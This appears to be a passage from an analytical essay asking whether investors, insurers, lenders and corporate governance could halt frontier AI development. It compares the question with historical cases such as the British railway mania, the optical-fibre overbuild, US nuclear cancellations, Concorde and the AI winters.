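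Critics reply that this bet pays only if other people become convinced in time. Suppose a trader knows that AI will kill everyone in 2035. If most savers notice in 2033, rates rise and the trader has two years to enjoy the winnings. If they never notice, bonds keep their price until the last day and the trader wins nothing. The trader also needs others to be convinced in time if AI will instead make everyone so rich that the winnings no longer matter. In both cases, the trader is betting on when ordinary savers will change their minds. On this view, interest rates reflect the opinions of people with savings more than the forecasts of experts.

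Chow and colleagues suggest that people with this knowledge could also borrow cheaply now and spend the money, without having to convince anyone else. But banks limit how much they lend to people who plan to spend it, and tens of millions of people would probably have to save less before world interest rates moved noticeably.

An investor who expects AI to become very powerful without ending the world has a much easier way to profit. Spark Capital put $75 million into Anthropic in 2023, and by this autumn its stake was worth $7 billion, according to The Business Times. Such bets can pay off before AI transforms the world, because share prices rise as other investors become more hopeful. Investors who foresee AI's success can therefore earn enormous returns, and their bets send money to developers, whereas there is almost no money to be made from foreseeing a catastrophe that kills everyone.

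Interest rates have been rising around the world in 2026. In November, the governor of Ireland's central bank said he expected the European Central Bank to raise its main rate in December for the third time this year. These increases are weak evidence that savers have started to expect upheaval from AI. Central banks raise rates when inflation is high, and Ireland's central bank attributes most of the euro area's inflation to energy prices, which conflict in the Middle East has pushed up further. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to change the world. Telling these causes apart would require looking at long-term rates after inflation and finding out whether people are saving less because of AI.

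### Insurance and liability

If investors don't price the danger, the law can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and insurers can then charge for the risk in advance. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. An insurer that covers all of it has to charge at least $100 million a year. If the developer halves the risk, a well-informed insurer can charge $50 million less. The lower premium raises profits every year, including years when nothing goes wrong, which gives even short-term investors a reason to want safety.

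Liability alone can't make investors price in the full damage of the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash after its listing, according to The Irish Times. That would cover less than a quarter of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and a disaster ten times worse would cost its shareholders no more.

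Insurance may make companies careless, because someone else will pay for their losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can more than make up for this if they inspect their customers, charge riskier ones more, make them bear part of each loss and refuse cover to those that ignore safety rules. But some insurers have instead underpriced risks to win customers, or settled for box-ticking.

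In practice, AI developers have very little insurance compared with the damage they might do. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement, and far too little to affect how a developer behaves. In the example above, the insurer would pay at most $300 million of the $100 billion, so the risk would add only about $300,000 a year to the premium.

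Insurers had refused to provide broader cover, partly because they feared enormous court awards against young companies. Anthropic tells investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophic accident. An insurer can pay for many house fires because they rarely happen together, but one AI system could harm millions of customers on the same day.

Other businesses that use AI face gaps in coverage too. Their ordinary policies, such as those for general liability, professional mistakes and cyberattacks, may cover harm from AI if they don't mention it. But insurers are now writing broad exclusions for AI and selling separate policies for it, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers did the same with cyberattacks, which they first covered without meaning to, then excluded, and eventually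 covered under special policies. If AI insurance follows this path, insurers will price common accidents, such as a chatbot's bad advice, long before they cover a catastrophe.

The insurers' refusal is informative because judging risks is their business. They assessed the danger and stayed out, much as the claim says patient investors would, but development continued. OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money to pay for lawsuits instead, so its investors were carrying a risk that insurers had turned down.

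*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would sell the policies, and a developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. With no rivals, the insurer wouldn't have to compete for customers by charging too little or asking fewer questions. The paper's author, who works for a company in the AI insurance business that might benefit from such a law, acknowledges that this arrangement is unlikely to arise without one.

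No insurance payout can compensate anyone for human extinction, so compulsory insurance would have to work by preventing disasters. A developer without cover couldn't legally operate, however many investors wanted its shares. If no insurer would accept the risk, development would have to stop, but only because lawmakers had made insurance compulsory.

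## Who can build without investors' consent

The claim's fourth premise is that AI development stops if patient investors refuse to fund it. That is true only if developers can't continue without those investors. When insurers refused to cover developers' largest risks, the developers carried on without the cover.

Existing shareholders can refuse consent by voting against the managers, and potential buyers of new shares or bonds can refuse by declining to invest. A company may be vulnerable to only one of these. The table lists AI developers from least to most dependent on outside money, meaning money other than a government's taxes or what a company earns from its own business.

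| Who is building | Need for outside money | Can shareholders outvote the people in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Little, because they can tax | They have no shareholders |
| Cash-rich companies under founder control, such as Meta | Only to spend more than the business brings in | No |
| Listed companies with dispersed owners, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Only to spend more than the business brings in | Yes, in principle |
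| Start-ups that lose money, such as OpenAI | Constant | Depends on the company |

The order is approximate. Microsoft still brings in more cash than it spends, while Meta no longer does. Anthropic has the voting rules of a founder-controlled company and a start-up's need for computing power, but it has more cash than most large companies.

### Shares with extra votes

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg's stake is nearly all Class B, so he has about 60.6% of the votes although he owns only 13.4% of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Class B shares become Class A shares if he sells them, so an outsider can't buy his control.

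In 2026, Meta shareholders voted on a proposal against this structure, and it got 26.5% of the votes. The blogger corpgov calculates in *Meta AGM Results* that it would have got 85.2% without Zuckerberg's votes.

Selling new one-vote shares would gradually weaken Zuckerberg's control. By the figures above, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion of them before the other shareholders could outvote him. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, estimates that Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way. But Zuckerberg told the directors he wouldn't support any large share sale that reduced his voting power. Meta is therefore creating Class C shares, which carry no votes.

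A committee of Meta's independent directors negotiated the terms with Mark Zuckerberg over eight months and 33 meetings. It asked for his extra votes to lapse if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake, and he refused. At one point its members discussed resigning. In October 2026, companies that hold Zuckerberg's shares approved the change with 56.1% of the votes. Meta told the other shareholders in its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) that it wasn't asking for their votes.

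This arrangement affects which risks Meta takes. If Meta wastes $200 billion on AI, Zuckerberg bears about $27 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear $173 billion. He also gets only 13.4% of any profit, but if Meta succeeds, he alone gets to run one of the companies that build superintelligence.

Anthropic's founders control a different kind of share, a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by seven of the founders holds the share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't reduce the 50.1%. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, Financial Express reports, so together they have about 61%, almost the same as Zuckerberg.

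But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Public shareholders could gain some influence if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders can't agree. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

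Investors could refuse to buy shares in companies like these, but they rarely do. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in such technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have done slightly worse. These figures help explain why investors who care about returns keep accepting extra votes for founders, but they don't show that the extra votes improve returns, because founders with a very promising company may be able to demand more control.

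### What Meta did when its shares fell

On its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on October 29, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year and "notably larger" growth in 2026. Zuckerberg argued that Meta should build early in case superintelligence arrived soon. If it came late, he said, Meta could use the extra capacity to improve existing apps and advertising, or stop building for a while. The shares fell 11%, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

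Meta went on to double its spending. By October 2026 it was planning capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. It funded part of this by stopping share buybacks, on which it had spent $26.3 billion in 2025, and by borrowing. Its debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to about $81 billion a year later.

Meta's shares fell 9% and 8% after two further sets of results. Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet* reports that they fell another 7% in October 2026, after Meta warned that it would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Four days later, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

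Not all investors were hostile, though. The shares were still up about 6% for the year just before those October results, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

Zuckerberg had already explained why a lower share price wouldn't change his mind. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg says spending billions on AI is safer than risking delay* (2025), he said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, had told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a far greater risk than overinvesting. Both executives meant the risk of missing out on the technology rather than its dangers.

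Mark Zuckerberg wasn't confident that Meta's AI spending would produce a good model. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* describes a podcast in which he and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before they knew whether it would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had repeatedly warned them that failure would be enormously expensive. Her warning might have carried more weight at a company with dispersed owners, where the chief executive could lose the job.

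### If nobody outside would pay

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Its operations therefore generated about $32.8 billion in cash, or $131 billion a year at that rate. If outside investors gave Meta no more money, it could still spend almost as much as it plans to this year, but it couldn't keep doubling its spending.

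Meta might also struggle to meet its existing spending commitments. The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026) reports that these total about $825 billion, more than six years of cash flow at the current rate, and Meta has other bills to pay.

Companies that expect investors to become reluctant can raise money before that happens. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's committee wanted to "secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", even though Meta had enough for its current needs. Anthropic has done this on a larger scale. It had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June 2026, and its listing in November brought in another $91.6 billion. Together these sums would cover about two years of its five largest computing deals, at their average yearly cost, even if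 it had no revenue. A pension fund that decided in 2027 that AI was a bad investment could not take that money back.

A company's dependence on investors can change quickly in either direction. In 2025 Zuckerberg said a downturn might threaten companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they depended on outside fundraising. A year later Anthropic had far more cash than Meta, and Meta was raising money too.

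### What lenders can refuse

Lenders have restrained some companies more effectively than shareholders have. One is Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. Credit default swaps insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay. In November 2025, five-year swaps on Oracle's debt cost 1.25% of the insured amount each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The price reached 2.88% in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, and 3.93% on December 4.

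If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, an insurance price of 3.93% a year would cover a default risk of about 6.6% a year, or more than a quarter over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because the sellers also want a profit.

Oracle now pays 7% to 8.65% on new bonds, compared with about 5.1% for ten-year US government debt, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. It also gives the rise over three months in the spread, the extra yield that investors demand over safer debt:

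| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points | Extra yearly interest on $10 billion of new debt |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 0.18 | $18 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 | $178 million |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 | $557 million |

For the large cloud companies, the increase is negligible. CoreWeave's bonds yield about 17.5%, which would make a new data centre much harder to justify, though the earnings it needs would not rise in proportion to the yield. By the method used earlier for $1 trillion of data centres, raising the required return from 10% to 17.5% raises the necessary yearly earnings by roughly a quarter, from $213 billion to about $269 billion. Chips wear out so fast that most of the money goes on replacing them, whatever the interest rate. Refusing to lend therefore does more to stop a project than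 charging a higher rate.

Oracle may be approaching that point. Standard & Poor's rates its debt BBB−, one step above the level at which many bond funds may no longer hold it. In late October, Oracle promised investors a limit on new financing until its 2030 financial year and used up the whole allowance within a week by selling $20 billion of shares and bonds, according to aktiencheck.de's *Oracle Anleihen*. In its latest reported quarter, it spent $28.5 billion on investment while its business brought in $23.1 billion. It would have to cut investment by about a fifth to fund it entirely from its own cash flow.

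Lenders don't always have to trust the developer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are one step below investment grade, yet banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of chips for it. A separate company will own the chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if the chips are worth less than expected.

Smaller companies have fewer such options. Elon Musk warned in October that companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres were finding it hard to borrow in debt markets, and that more than 200 firms could be in trouble. If he is right, then if lenders refused to fund AI, more of its development would be left to companies like Meta and Google, which depend least on investors' consent.

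Investors could stop OpenAI more easily than any other frontier developer. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss would be about $44 billion a year, which it needs outside funding to cover. In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fallen almost 20% short of its revenue target for the fourth quarter. The news pushed the price of insuring Oracle's debt to a record high because OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, according to a later aktiencheck.de article, also titled *Oracle Anleihen*. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle would lose income it needs to repay its lenders, and might have to stop building for other developers too.

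This is the best evidence for the fourth premise. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars a year, and the industry can't keep growing at its present pace without outside money. But the investors applying the pressure worry about whether OpenAI can pay its bills in the next few years. They haven't looked decades ahead and decided that advanced AI is a mistake, and they would probably return if revenue recovered.

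### Governments as a replacement

Governments have so far given AI developers more encouragement than money. In January 2025 President Trump made it American policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance". That week, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, at the White House, but the federal government didn't offer to pay for it. In July the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts are worth about a thousandth of what five large technology companies will spend this year. In August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using subsidies it had already promised.

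The United States government could pay for much more. Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, so taking over the technology companies' $800 billion of spending would increase it by more than a tenth. Congress would have to approve a programme almost as large as the defence budget, which seems unlikely except in an emergency. Keeping a single laboratory going would be far easier. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's computing for research and internal use costs about $12 billion a year, less than 0.2% of federal spending.

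China's government is more directly involved. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the government set up a third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the state would supply up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) of that year's AI investment, more than half of the national total. Even 400 billion yuan is only 7% of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026. State-owned banks could lend much more if the government told them to, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy. Refusal by private investors would therefore matter less in China than a shortage of chips.

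The Gulf states want AI to provide income when oil no longer does. Abu Dhabi has a stake in Stargate, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company it launched in May 2025. These governments have large savings but also many other uses for them. The world's sovereign wealth funds hold $15 trillion. If they moved 1% of that into AI each year, they would provide $150 billion, less than a fifth of the five companies' spending. Gulf funds hold only part of the $15 trillion, so they could rescue one or two developers but couldn't replace Wall Street's funding.

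No government seems able to replace private capital at the present scale without a major political decision. But the fourth premise requires development to stop, and a government that wanted to keep one frontier developer running could afford to.

### What cheap open models make possible

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Investors can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. People can run one on rented computers, and adapting it to a new task can cost very little. So even if every investor left tomorrow, AI would remain at least as capable as the best open model.

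Some developers have also trained strong models cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund and used the fund's money, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. That is roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year. The comparison understates DeepSeek's costs, because its figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek also used approaches that richer companies had explored first.

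Falling costs could eventually let small groups match today's most advanced models. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $5 billion to train today would cost about $78 million in four years, which a single rich person could pay. Progress would probably slow if the large companies stopped funding research, so it may take longer than four years. Investors could delay the next capability, but falling costs make it hard for them to prevent any particular one permanently.

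### Control can also be used to stop

A founder who can ignore investors can do so whether they want less spending or more. Zuckerberg therefore doesn't face the threat Stuart Russell describes, that investors would remove a chief executive who stopped racing to develop AI. Anthropic's public shareholders also can't remove its leaders against the founders' wishes, and a majority of its board answers to a trust with no financial interest in the company.

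Anthropic's directors would also have a legal defence. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a wider purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the company has insulated itself from investor pressure in order to pursue that purpose. If four founders and the trust agreed on a year's pause, shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

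When control is concentrated, the outcome therefore depends on a few people. They could pause development when a company with dispersed owners never would, or continue it long after most shareholders wanted to stop. So far Zuckerberg has used his control to spend more, and Anthropic's leaders say they won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

Their contracts also make stopping more expensive every year. Anthropic, for example, would still owe its three main cloud suppliers about $252 billion if it stopped. Zuckerberg could end Meta's AI research without asking anyone, but Meta would still have to pay for its data centres, most obviously by renting them to other AI developers.

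## Earlier technologies that lost money, and which of them stopped

Investors lost heavily on British railways in the 1840s and on optical fibre around 2000, yet people went on using both. Other technologies with poor returns did stall, among them nuclear power in the United States, supersonic airliners and, twice, AI itself. Four questions help to show how much the poor returns had to do with it:

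1. Did investors foresee the loss, or learn of it afterwards?
2. Did the assets outlive the companies that paid for them?
3. Did governments step in?
4. Did regulation or public opposition do part of the work?

The best evidence for the claim would be a technology that stopped because investors foresaw a loss and stayed out, without much help from governments.

### British railways

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Over the next five years, Parliament approved nearly 10,000 more. Private investors supplied almost all the money. In 1847 they spent about £44 million on construction, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that the same share of the American economy in 2010 would have been more than $1 trillion.

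By the end of 1849, the best-known index of railway shares had fallen 64% from its 1845 peak. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) blames high costs and low revenues more than fraud. The table's figures for the new lines come from both works, and its last row is calculated from the other three.

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
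| Share of revenue spent on running the line | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly return on the construction cost | 6% | 1.25–2.5% |

British railways took in £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko estimates that investors were implicitly counting on annual revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey from which readers could have worked out that the industry's profits would be meagre, but they ignored it.

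The people who bought British railway shares weren't all foolish, and they included Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) challenges the idea that amateurs dominated the boom. Some economists also dispute that share prices were irrational, because prices moved broadly in line with dividends and growth.

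An earlier success helped mislead investors. A smaller railway boom in the 1830s had also looked like madness, and its shares had crashed too, but the lines went on to pay good dividends. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it wildly speculative and profitable. People who ignored the sceptics in the 1830s had done well, so they ignored them again. AI's sceptics now have a similar problem, because Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since they began warning that AI wouldn't be profitable.

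Investors eventually stopped funding new lines. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846 and only 8 in 1850. But companies went on building lines they had already started, because even a small return on a finished railway was better than none. Even in 1850 they spent more on construction than in any year before 1845. By 1852 they had completed about 60% of the planned network of nearly 12,000 miles.

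The rest of the growth came later. Investors returned for another boom in the 1860s. Harford (2025) notes in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that Odlyzko calls this boom a disaster for them. Odlyzko also thinks it debatable whether society gained more from it than investors lost. By the early 1920s, Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway. In 1845 the satirist William Aytoun had mocked an imaginary line through the Scottish Highlands, which readers connected with a real proposal for the valley of Strathfillan. By 1894 the valley had two railways.

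The British government didn't rescue the shareholders. Its main contribution was to help railway companies build by letting them force landowners to sell. Opponents of railways had little influence by then, so the slump after 1847 is a fairly clean example of investors slowing a technology by themselves, though only after they had lost their money.

### Optical fibre

Telecommunications companies spent nearly half a trillion dollars on networks from 1996 to 2001 and took on nearly $300 billion of debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Too Much, Too Soon for Telecom* (2002). Much of the overbuilding was in long-distance fibre, the glass cable that carries data between cities.

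Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* reports that industry officials were saying internet traffic doubled every 90 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 4,600 and the second by 8. A company that planned for the first rate would have almost no customers for its cable, even though the internet was growing very fast.

Companies had more cable than their traffic needed, so they cut their prices. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, a fall of 89%. Several large network owners filed for bankruptcy.

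Experts disagree about whether investors could have known. Blair Levin, a former official at the American telecommunications regulator, told a conference covered by Knowledge at Wharton that nobody could have predicted in 1996 how much capacity the internet would need. Odlyzko argues that the arithmetic was even easier than for the railways, and that the few people who did it were ignored. In a 2001 article quoted by Gerena, Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam of Columbia University argued that a 1996 law had encouraged the boom by making the industry seem more predictable to investors, who then supplied plenty of cheap capital.

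The cable stayed in the ground, and Atkinson told Gerena that buyers could get bankrupt companies' assets for "one cent on the dollar". A buyer who pays so little can charge low prices and still make a profit. According to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*, the spare capacity was carrying Netflix and Zoom traffic a decade later. The original investors' losses therefore made the internet cheaper for later companies.

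### Airlines

Airline investors have had decades of warning about poor returns, whereas investors in railways and fibre could say they were surprised. McKinsey's *Which Aviation Subsectors are Flying High, and Which Face Turbulence?* (2026) finds that the airline industry's return on invested capital has been below its cost of capital every year since at least 1996. IATA, the industry's trade association, expects a return of 4.3% in 2026, against a cost of capital of 8.5% (*Middle East disruptions, high fuel prices halve airline industry profitability*, 2026). It also expects airlines to carry 5.1 billion passengers that year.

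In 2025, a better year, airlines earned 6.6%. At that rate $100 grows to $189 in ten years, compared with $226 at 8.5%, so the investor makes money but would have made more elsewhere. Some airline investors have done much worse. American airlines lost $59 billion on domestic flights from 1979 to 2009, according to *The Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines* (Picker, 2011), which summarizes research by the economist Severin Borenstein. Borenstein attributes the poor results mainly to the collapse in demand after the September 11, 2001 attacks and to competition from airlines with much lower costs.

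Airlines still find investors, for reasons that also apply to AI. Some airlines do well even when the industry as a whole doesn't. In McKinsey's sample, 36% earned more than their cost of capital in 2024. Other companies in the supply chain can also profit, including those that lease aircraft to airlines. If an airline goes bankrupt, the lessor can take the aircraft back and lease it to another. Many governments have also owned or subsidised a national airline, and the United States gave its airlines more than $50 billion of payroll support during the pandemic.

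Warren Buffett joked that a "far-sighted capitalist" at Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew, should have shot Orville Wright down as a favour to later investors (quoted in View from the Wing's *Why Airlines Keep Going Bankrupt Even When Flights Are Packed*). The claim about AI is very similar, except that it relies on investors withholding money rather than using force. Withholding money would not have stopped the Wrights, because they paid for their aircraft with the profits from their bicycle shop.

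### Nuclear power in the United States

American electricity companies bought all their early commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). The first of these plants weren't finished until 1968 and 1969, so the early buyers knew little about what reactors would cost and consistently underestimated it.

Then they changed their minds. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons that the companies gave, often several for one reactor:

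| Reason | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

This is the best historical case for the claim. Investors made it expensive to raise money, and companies stopped building. In five cases, the companies said they stopped only because they lacked money.

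But regulation and public opposition make the case less clear. No company blamed regulation alone for a cancellation, but new safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and therefore harder to finance. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* argues that government policy, rather than any flaw in the economics, drove investors away. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led regulators to stop issuing operating licences for ten months, but it can't have started the decline. Every reactor ordered after 1974 had been cancelled or was inactive by the time of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984).

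Electricity companies could also cancel reactors unusually easily. Most were local monopolies, so a company could cancel a reactor and burn coal instead without losing its customers to a rival that finished one. The Energy Information Administration calculates that under the most common arrangement, investors bore only about a third of the cost of a cancelled plant, and electricity customers and taxpayers paid the rest.

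Some companies abandoned projects that were nearly finished. Cincinnati Gas & Electric gave up on its Zimmer nuclear reactor in 1984, when it was 97% complete, and converted it to burn coal, according to Power Magazine. Railway companies had finished their lines because they had already spent so much, but sunk costs don't always keep a project going, especially if finishing it requires a regulator's approval.

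The finished reactors kept running, and they now produce about 17% of America's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Operators also learned to use them better, raising the average reactor's output from about 50% of its maximum in the early 1970s to about 90% by 2002, where it has stayed. Building started again on a small scale this century, when a Georgia utility added two reactors with the help of federal loan guarantees.

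### Supersonic airliners

Governments paid for supersonic airliners from the start. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together in 1962, and the Soviet Union built a rival, the Tupolev Tu-144. The American government paid for most of the development of a larger Boeing aircraft until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Members of Congress objected to the cost, and campaigners objected to the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere.

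Airlines had reserved more than 70 Concordes, but nearly all the airlines dropped out in the 1970s because the aircraft carried few passengers and burned a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned supersonic civilian flights over land. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, put it into regular service. They flew 14 Concordes between 1976 and 2003, and nobody has carried paying passengers at supersonic speed since.

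Airlines expected to lose money on Concorde and refused to buy it, as expected if the profit motive stops unprofitable technologies. Government funding kept the project going anyway, but it couldn't create a market. Regulation helped prevent one from forming, as did competition from ordinary jets, which took a few hours longer to cross the Atlantic but had much lower fares.

### AI's earlier falls in funding

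AI researchers call a period of reduced funding and interest an "AI winter". Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93, although historians disagree about both.

Britain's Science Research Council helped fund AI research at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how, by the early 1970s, the council was worried that the research wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, and asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who was not an AI expert, to assess the field. His critical report led to large funding cuts in 1973. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Agar argues that the council had steered this apparently independent report from the beginning. Agar adds that Lighthill had always believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

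In the United States, the main funder of AI research was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It cut AI funding in 1973 and 1974, partly because it was disappointed with a speech recognition project. Congress had also been pressing the department to fund only research with a clear military use.

The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories more than they hurt the field. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the number of AI researchers grew steadily through the 1970s. He told a TWiT podcast that conferences also grew and research spread to more countries. The idea of a winter came mainly from people at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who had lost easy government money.

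Generous funding returned after about ten years, and rivalry between countries was a major reason. Japan announced a large national computing programme in the early 1980s, and Britain and the United States launched their own in 1983. Much of the money went to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

The second fall was more serious. In 1984 the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned businesses that enthusiasm was out of control and that disappointment would follow. Three years later, the billion-dollar AI industry began to collapse, according to Wikipedia. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in unexpected situations. Customers also stopped buying the specialised computers that ran them, because ordinary computers had become good enough. DARPA's computing office had a new director who thought little of expert systems, and it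 cut AI funding again.

In another article for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes what followed as a two-decade slump. A copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article dates the low point to the early 1990s and the start of the large increase in funding to about 2012, which was 25 years after the collapse.

Work on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, continued in the meantime. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, Yann LeCun and colleagues developed neural networks that could read handwritten cheques. The researchers needed little more than salaries and ordinary computers, so AT&T could support them while most investors and governments put their money elsewhere.

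Government agencies made most of the cuts in both falls in AI funding, because AI wasn't working well enough. Neither fall is an example of patient investors foreseeing a loss, and regulation and public opposition played little part in either.

### Why some technologies stopped

The technologies that stalled differ from the others in who could stop them and in what customers could use instead:

| Technology | Who could refuse to pay | What people could use instead |
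|---|---|---|
| Railways | Thousands of investors | Canals and horses |
| Optical fibre | Many companies and lenders | Older cables with less capacity |
| Airlines | Many investors, lenders and governments | Ships, trains and cars |
| US nuclear power | Electricity companies and their investors | Coal |
| Supersonic airliners | A few governments and airlines | Ordinary jets |
| AI before 1990 | A few agencies, and later some companies | Human experts and ordinary software |

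Supersonic airliners and early AI depended on a few large funders, so a few decisions stopped most of the work. Nuclear power had more funders, but coal could generate the same electricity, and a company that gave up on nuclear faced no penalty from competitors. By contrast, a town in 1850 had no good alternative to a railway, and somebody was usually willing to build one.

Today's AI has features of both groups. A handful of companies do most of the spending, as with supersonic airliners. But these companies have many sources of money, and a developer that gives up can lose its customers to a rival within months. Human workers are an alternative to AI in many jobs, but employers seem increasingly keen to pay for AI. On balance, AI looks more like the railways, though six technologies are far too few to establish a rule.

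### What the history leaves out

People remember successful technologies better than abandoned ones. Suppose that 100 technologies have poor returns, and that investors abandon 80 of them and keep funding the other 20. If historians write about 18 of the 20 but only 8 of the 80, then 69% of the cases in history books will be technologies that investors kept funding, although only 20% of the original 100 were. Investors may have stopped many technologies that nobody now has reason to study.

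This bias makes investors look weaker than they are, but it matters less for AI, which has already passed the stage at which most ideas are abandoned. It is fairer to compare AI with technologies that had already attracted a noticeable share of a country's investment, and failures that large are harder to forget.

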